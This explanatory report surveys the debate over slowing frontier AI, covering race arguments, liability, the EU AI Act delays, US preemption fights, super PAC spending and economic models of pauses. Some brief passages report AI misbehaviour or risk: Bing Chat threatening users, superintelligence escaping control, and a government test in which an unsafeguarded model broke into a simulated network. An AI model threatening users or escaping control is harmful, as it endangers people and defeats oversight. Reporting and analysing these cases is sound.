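People who fear catastrophe gain allies who have immediate grievances and local votes. Messages about jobs and children also did much better than messages about extinction in the Seismic Foundation's test. But the delay these campaigners win may not address the danger they fear. A data center with its own clean power supply could satisfy its neighbors and still be used to train a dangerous model. Campaigners also risk looking insincere if they complain about a town's water supply and lose interest once the company agrees to recycle the water.

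Critics of present harms gain urgency, the support of prominent scientists and a way to reach conservatives such as Bannon. But they may also help to advertise the technology, as Luccioni and LaCroix warned, and the resulting laws could leave out their own concerns. California's SB 53, for example, covers catastrophic risks from the largest developers but not biased hiring software at an ordinary employer.

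### "Whoever wins with AI wins"

Vice President JD Vance used the race narrative to argue against delay at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

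There are stronger arguments for racing than Vance's slogan. AI could give a country a large military advantage, and the leading country will probably have the most influence over how others use the technology. If AI speeds up AI research, a lost lead may also be hard to recover, because a rival six months ahead could use its better models to get further ahead. If the US paused alone, it would give up influence over the technology without removing the danger, since China could build the same system. A safe lead could even allow more caution, because a country that is a year ahead can spend some months on testing. Anthropic has used a version of this argument to support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

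When Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump responded with the race narrative. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the US led China, he wanted to keep it that way, and "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that the government could put up guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen".

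Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the assumption behind this. They think nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because the system would escape from whichever country built it. The case for a pause depends on how likely a catastrophe is. For example, suppose a government values winning alone at 100, a pause by both countries at 80 and a catastrophe at zero. If racing ends in catastrophe with probability *p* and in victory otherwise, its expected value is 100 × (1 − *p*), so the pause is better when *p* is above 20%.

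That result assumes that both countries would keep their word. If American officials expect China to continue in secret, pausing would leave the US facing much of the same danger and losing the race, so they might prefer to continue even at a high *p*. The race narrative is therefore a good argument against pausing alone but a weak one against seeking an agreement that inspectors could check. Trump didn't address such an agreement in his remarks.

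### Slow down, but don't ask for help

Sacks answered the same call differently, telling the companies to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reasoning that the companies, as the leading developers, could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to make it. He opposed their requests for a government approval process and for an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He thought market pressure and product liability, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, already disciplined the companies.

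This is hard to reconcile with Trump's argument that America must stay ahead of China, since a voluntary slowdown by its leading developers would do as much damage to that lead as a compulsory one. Sacks may have been calling the companies' bluff. If he meant it, he objected to the rules rather than the slower pace.

His advice also has a practical problem, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. That gives it a reason to want a joint agreement. But competitors that agree to restrict what they make can break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted the exemption. Sacks is right that companies could abuse such an exemption by using safety meetings to divide the market, so the government would have to limit what they discussed.

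Liability works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. A company that expects to pay for every injury has good reason to prevent injuries. But if a disaster costs $500 billion and the company is worth $50 billion, a court can't recover the other $450 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to prevent the disaster. Europe has chosen both liability and regulation. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

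Sacks had objected to approval systems before. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI". The article answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one example. The DMV comparison is also less damaging than Sacks intended, because California's DMV let Waymo expand for years before restricting its freeway trips.

### Is this a moral panic?

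The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972, in a study of how newspapers and officials exaggerated the threat from British youth gangs. In a moral panic, alarm leads to more alarm and grows out of proportion to the harm. New technologies often cause such panics. In the 1950s, Americans worried that comic books were turning children into criminals, and later generations had similar fears about video games.

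AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to produce propaganda and spam. The company released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember such episodes have some reason to discount the next warning, especially if it comes with a request for new government powers that would outlast the alarm.

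Sacks made the charge directly in September 2026. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." He also thought somebody was encouraging it. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". A year earlier, Sacks had accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

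Sacks can make both accusations at once, but neither shows that the fear is exaggerated. To show that, he would have to establish how large the danger is, which is what the two sides dispute. A list of past false alarms doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out the warnings that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline.

Alarm about AI also differs from the usual panic because some of it comes from inside the industry. Few comic book publishers thought that comics were dangerous, whereas more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government for ways to slow their own work. Their concern is hard to dismiss as fear of something they don't understand, though insiders can be wrong together, particularly if they work in the same few offices and read the same blogs.

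### Does delay cost lives?

Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and compared preventing a life-saving AI with murder. The reasoning is sound when the benefit is real. If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year and a rule delays it by a year, about 10,000 people who could have lived die. They are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are, while the victim of a faulty driverless car appears on the news.

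Driverless cars are the best example so far. Waymo's own figures imply that its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. At that rate, if a city kept Waymo from driving 100 million miles on its surface streets and people drove those miles instead, there would be roughly 310 more injury crashes. A council that wants to wait should have to explain why waiting justifies the additional crashes.

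Campaigners can accept this and still want to stop superintelligence, because the prohibition they propose would leave Waymo's cars and existing medical tools alone. The argument against delay is weaker for systems that don't exist than for products with measured benefits. Someone who dismisses estimates of extinction risk for lack of data can't rely on estimates of the lives superintelligence would save, which have no better data behind them. Campaigners add that a society can recover from a late cure but not from extinction, although people would still die waiting for the cure.

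Delay would also have an economic cost. Fortune quoted Sacks in May 2026 as saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". If growth really depends that heavily on one industry, a pause would hurt the economy. That dependence would also make it hard for the government to restrain the industry, even if it had good evidence of danger.

### Evidence before rules

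Many opponents of restrictions want to delay the rules instead. When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill because they thought it put too much emphasis on hypothetical risks. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, argued that lawmakers should leave existing rules in place until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. A chatbot adds little danger if it repeats bomb-making instructions from a library book, but it could add a lot if it corrects a would-be bomber's mistakes.

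This is a reasonable standard for expensive and irreversible rules. A law that banned open-source models over a danger that turned out to be small would do damage for little benefit, and the companies it closed wouldn't reopen when Congress repealed it.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence matters but object to waiting for it. They argue that companies control much of the evidence and have reasons to withhold it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Past safety can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986.

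Casper and colleagues use a quiz to compare the AI debate with those over tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three similar-sounding appeals for more evidence, without names, and ask readers who made them. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a physicist who argued against climate action in 1990, and the third from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. In the earlier debates, industries had paid for research that cast doubt on the harm and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same happening in AI, and report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

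The quiz shows that this kind of language is easy to misuse, but not that Lofgren misused it. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a mass-casualty disaster. The same request for proof can therefore be stalling in one debate and reasonable in another. The tobacco comparison can also support opposing arguments. Kayser-Bril used it against companies that exaggerate future risks, and Casper and colleagues use it against people who play them down.

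Opponents' better argument separates rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it. With food, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. Casper and colleagues concede that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with the second kind of rule, which produces the missing information. They list 15 such rules, including registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the US had one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since adopted several for the largest developers.

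Opponents reply that even light early rules can target the wrong models. Many laws use the cost or computing power of training to decide which models to cover, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that both can be poor measures of danger. They consider the resulting paperwork a negligible burden, which seems right for Google but less certain for a small company that has to hire a lawyer to find out whether the law applies. They also admit that reports could lead to stricter laws, but they don't count this as an objection because lawmakers would be responding to what they had learned.

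### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the argument about timing. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the first draft largely left out the technology that soon dominated the debate. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the member governments later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. Lawmakers noticed the gap in time to fix it, so the case supports writing rules that are easy to amend at least as well as it supports waiting.

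The Act's strictest duties for developers of high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on July 27, changed that date.

| High-risk systems | Old date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring, education, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
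| AI built into regulated products, often as a safety component | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Officials gave practical and economic reasons, neither of which implies that the systems turned out to be safe. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one that August. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister whose government steered the amendments through, called them a step toward "a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

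National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat this as a broad pause on regulation. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendments also prohibit more uses of AI. One new ban, on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026.

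People who wanted less regulation were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only give Brussels more time. This criticism is fair of the main duties. Postponing them to December 2027 does not make them any lighter, and if they are sensible, job applicants will have gone 16 months without them.

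### Overriding the states

In the US, opponents of state AI laws have tried to get the federal government to override those laws. They argue that a start-up can't follow 50 different sets of rules and that a few large states shouldn't decide policy for the whole country. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's executive order of December 2025 tied American dominance in AI to companies being "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

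| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most of them for ten years | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and threats to withhold funding | Signed, but an order can't repeal a state law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Override for three years | Not law |
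| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override, paired with federal safety duties | Not law |

The House bill of 2025 would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI rules, rather than on the technology, compared with the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested. Its supporters assumed, as supporters of any moratorium do, that waiting too long was a safer mistake than acting too soon. State officials answered that the bill would leave people unprotected, because Congress had nothing to replace the laws it would block.

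More recent proposals offer something in exchange for preempting state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft goes further. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A campaigner who fears catastrophe might accept that bargain, while someone worried about biased hiring software could lose the protection of a state law and get little in return.

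Congress has moved slowly. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in September as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". The state laws stand until Congress acts or a court strikes them down.

### Election spending

The industry has also tried to choose who writes the rules, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its main donors.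 Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, not on the light regulation that Leading the Future favors.

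The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, including Public First's own, and a bad year for Republicans explains this at least as well as anger about AI. Public First therefore overstated the result when it described the election as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

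Success rates are no more informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC could boast of winning 92% of its races. All 74 of the clear or likely favorites it backed won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as both parties' voters turned against them. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

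The money may still delay rules in a way that election results don't reveal. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and a legislator who saw $8.1 million go into defeating Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. The spending can also have the opposite effect. Bores said afterward that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

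## When is waiting the careful choice?

A regulator can err by blocking a new technology that would have been safe, which denies people its benefits, or by allowing one that turns out to be harmful. Waiting usually means losing part of the benefit of a safe technology, and it protects people from a harmful one only if somebody uses the time well.

Advocates of caution tend to stress the harmful technologies that are mistakenly allowed, while advocates of innovation stress the safe ones that arrive late or never. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that both camps can use the same method. Under the innovation principle, which the European Commission applies to AI, governments should check that their rules leave room for innovation. According to Kaivanto, the weak forms of the two principles share a core requirement, which is to count the full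 expected loss from both kinds of mistake.

The regulator then compares those costs. If wrongly allowing the technology would be far worse than wrongly blocking it, the regulator should show a red light. If wrongly blocking it would be far worse, the light should be green. When the costs are closer, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. The regulator might use a regulatory sandbox, a trial with a time limit and few users, to learn more while limiting any damage.

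This won't satisfy supporters of strong precaution, who want proof of safety however much the public loses in the meantime. Two regulators who follow Kaivanto's method can also reach opposite decisions if they estimate the losses differently, and for AI most of those estimates are guesses.

### What a year of waiting has to teach

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, and costs 400 if it is harmful. The expected value of using it now is

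0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50

If the regulator waits a year, a safe technology is worth only 90, because people have missed a year of benefits. During that year, researchers discover a harmful technology with probability *q*, and they never raise a false alarm. The regulator blocks the technology if they find harm and allows it otherwise, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × 400 = 41 + 40*q*

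Waiting is therefore better only when *q* is above 0.225, so in this example the regulator has to learn quite a lot from the delay. If the researchers learn nothing, waiting is worth 9 less than going ahead, and the same danger arrives a year later. If they are certain to detect harm, waiting is worth 81.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the researchers would wrongly judge one in ten safe technologies to be harmful, the year's wait is worthwhile only if they have at least about a 43% chance of catching a harmful one.

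If the stakes are higher and a harmful technology would do 4,000 in damage, using it now is worth −310, so the regulator should block it. A year of research would justify lifting the ban only if it had at least an 80% chance of exposing a harmful technology, because a clean result from less sensitive research wouldn't be reassuring enough. This is the strongest argument for a prohibition with no end date, such as the one the Future of Life Institute wants for superintelligence, and it depends as much on the 10% chance that the technology is harmful as on the 4,000 in damage.

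The example also assumes that society can't stop the damage once it has started. Suppose the regulator could instead withdraw a harmful technology after a loss of only 40. Using it now would then be worth 86, more than waiting could achieve even with perfect research.

### When the damage is permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give permanent damage as the main reason for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date, after which some sectors can't switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to drop chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. The damage also grows with the technology's capabilities.

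In this model, society learns simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, whether or not anybody uses the technology. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, beginning where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Companies left to themselves move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Surprisingly, if a disaster would be very damaging, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because any permanent damage would also be greater.

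Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's growth advantage is 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points.

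Those figures are a poor guide to how long today's AI should take to spread. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses no benefits at first. Under the model's formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower-growing case. Many companies already find AI useful, so an early delay would lose more benefits than it does in the example. Acemoglu and Lensman stress the "huge amount of uncertainty" about the inputs, and they accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

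### When harms appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society can learn about harms without using AI. Gans calls learning without use "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show. In the two-period model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt, may or may not see evidence of harm, and then chooses again.

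Learning by doing can justify a gamble that would otherwise be a bad one. Suppose that a year of use is worth 100 if AI is safe and costs 400 if it isn't, and that the planner values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. With nothing to learn, adoption pays only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If a year of full use would reveal the truth and the planner could then stop, adoption pays up to a 32% chance of harm. (This uses a corrected version of the threshold in Gans's January 2024 draft, which has a sign error.)

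The table shows how each kind of learning affects early adoption, compared with a planner who can't learn. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How society learns | If it can stop using AI | If it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

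Different AI systems belong in different parts of this table. Waymo's trouble with construction zones showed up on the road, and California could take the cars off the freeway again, which favors small trials. But a company can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. A lab can check whether a model gives dangerous instructions, though Gans doubts that it could predict how students or social media users would change their behavior over several years. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* concludes that small experiments are better than a pause, as long as they happen while the damage can still be limited, but that advice doesn't help if the harm is extinction.

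*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In the paper's model, a regulator oversees a company that can expand a technology but can't later shrink it. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares more about success, or less about harm, than society does. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company is learning or how biased the company is.

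Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the company can expand in each period, and the regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in. The company is keener to expand than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it must see value in holding back, and society shares that value. Among policies with this guarantee, a speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

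This result supports pacing rather than a moratorium or a free market, but the proof doesn't establish what the speed limit should be or provide a good way to measure scale. The model also includes only one company, so it doesn't account for competitors speeding up when that company slows down.

### How long can a pause last?

A pause carries some risk even without a rival, because existing systems stay in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares that risk with how much another month of safety research would reduce the risk from later development. If the month cuts the later risk from 10% to 9.2%, for example, the pause is worthwhile only if existing systems have less than a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe during that month. This simple comparison works only if the developer resumes exactly where it left off, whereas a lab that keeps acquiring chips during the pause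 will restart with more computing power.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that keeps going when the leader stops. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead, but the rival needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. At first, the rival makes 81% of its progress by copying the leader's methods. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

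The 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calculated how much copying would make them consistent. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A country that overestimates how much its rival depends on copying could therefore pause for far too long.

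A joint pause avoids this problem if both sides comply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that such a pause is in each country's interest once the cost of losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. But each side might still gain by cheating, and Gan's model shows why the temptation could grow.

Suppose both countries stop developing more capable AI but go on installing chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret program could close it in less and less time. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader, but after two years of compliance it would need only 5.7 months. Because the leader has less time to notice and respond, inspections have to become more intensive, until the pause is no longer worth the inspections to the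 two governments.

| Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main version | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It can't start |

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the US and China pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's main assumptions, that is more than three times too long, although cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips would allow a longer pause. The direction of these effects is more believable than the estimated lengths in months, because Gan chose the value of winning and the cost of inspections for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of the choices.

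Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even if it is temporary. In the main example, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited the full three years would fall behind but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that final result matters, the pause looks easier to sustain. However, in the model, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is initially enough to deter cheating, because a government that calmly weighs gains and losses would not risk it at those odds. A nervous government would probably demand a much higher chance of detection.

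The benefit of the pause is equally uncertain. After a two-year joint pause, the probability of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both programs, for instance by using its AI for defense. If the other country's program remains dangerous, the probability is 79%.

### Counting the people who die waiting

Unlike these models, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts the people who might have lived longer if superintelligence had arrived sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly of disease and aging. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make extinction risk from AI a serious subject, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

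The simplest version of the argument considers only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

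Bostrom then allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the wait that maximizes life expectancy:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
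| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if it achieves nothing, as in the worked example, and the wait is short if research moves very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a company has built a superintelligent system and before it deploys it widely, when researchers can test the real system. The paper advises developing the system quickly and pausing before its full release ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), which is close to the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's prohibition. The pause should continue if the tests keep failing.

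The best length of wait depends on values as well as facts. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch now. Bostrom regards the general pattern of modest delays as robust, but a government could get almost any launch date from the model by choosing its assumptions.

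The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year for everybody, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. But 62 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8%, because most people die when they are old. In the table's case where the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, while fewer than one person in a hundred dies. Waiting the whole year is clearly better for life expectancy than stopping after eight months, and the best wait is probably several years.

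In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects more fundamentally that Bostrom leaves out future generations. If extinction also prevents billions of future lives, even a small reduction in the risk could justify a long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom sets future people aside for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom finds this too convenient, because policymakers may act on the part Bostrom chose to publish.

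Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and immediate death, and one version of the model includes some aversion to risk. But people also care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as whether humanity survives after they die. Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people have less to lose by waiting, so an average obscures a conflict of interest between the two groups.

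Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation is no substitute for that consent, even if its inputs are accurate. Polls in which most Americans want superintelligence to wait suggest that consent would be hard to get, although pollsters haven't told respondents that they might miss out on a much longer life because of the delay.

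## Have calls to slow down slowed frontier AI?

A call to slow down has worked if companies trained, improved or released their most capable models later than they otherwise would have. Researchers can't observe what companies would have done without the call, so they have to infer it from the trend before the call. For example, if the largest training runs had been growing fourfold every year and then stopped growing for six months after a call, that would be evidence that the call had worked.

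The break should also come long enough after the call for the call to have caused it. A frontier model takes months to train, so a call in September can't much affect a model released in October. Companies that agreed with the call should slow down more than those that ignored it. The break also has to be hard to explain in other ways, because a chip shortage, a failed training run or a security incident can delay a model too, and companies normally leave gaps between generations.

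Training, capability and releases need to be checked separately for a slowdown, because a company can hold back a finished model and still use it to build the next one.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter became news, and the total later passed 30,000. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google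 DeepMind or Anthropic.

Google, Anthropic and Meta all released new models within six months of the call for a pause, but no company released one clearly more powerful than GPT-4 until 2024. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Both facts are consistent with a pause, but OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, nearly three years after GPT-3, so a gap of a year was not unusual.

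AI companies kept training larger models after the letter. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, and presented the finished model that December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest Gemini took about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Google was therefore almost certainly training a model covered by the letter's proposed pause during the months when the pause would have applied. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which Epoch estimates took roughly 20 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. That increase works out to nearly fivefold growth a year, in line with the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch had measured since 2010.

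A pause might not have shown up in these figures. At four- to fivefold growth a year, computation roughly doubles in six months, so a six-month pause that everyone observed would have left the largest training run at about half its expected size. Outsiders' estimates for secretive companies can easily be wrong by that much. Better evidence that the letter failed is that Google kept training and no major lab announced that it had stopped because of the letter.

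Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have achieved little anyway, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to make later models safe, he says, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for technical research, but a weaker one to pausing to write rules, because legislators could have set up an inspectorate before any model was capable of deception.

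### Two models held back

OpenAI's GPT-2 shows that delaying a model's release can do little to slow AI development. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, with about a twelfth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the full one. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two young researchers from Brown University had built and published a copy of about the same size, using around $50,000 worth of computing, and Nvidia had announced a language model more than five times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI also continued its research, and in 2020 it presented GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

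The delay gave researchers some time to study how people might misuse the model, as intended. But because the copy appeared in August, the delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months rather than nine.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model too good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It let selected companies and maintainers of important software use the model so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The general public got its first model of the same class about two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, as The Decoder reported in June.

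Anthropic's rivals were not far behind. EM360Tech (2026) estimated in June that other companies could have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly with weaker safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

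Two months may have been valuable to a bank with a serious flaw in its software. The number of weaknesses the partners fixed before Fable 5 came out is the right measure of that benefit, but it has little to do with the pace of AI. Anthropic had already trained Mythos when it decided to restrict it.

### From the July letter to the White House

The calls in 2026 came from people who could act on them. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It did not commit to pausing unless its competitors did too.

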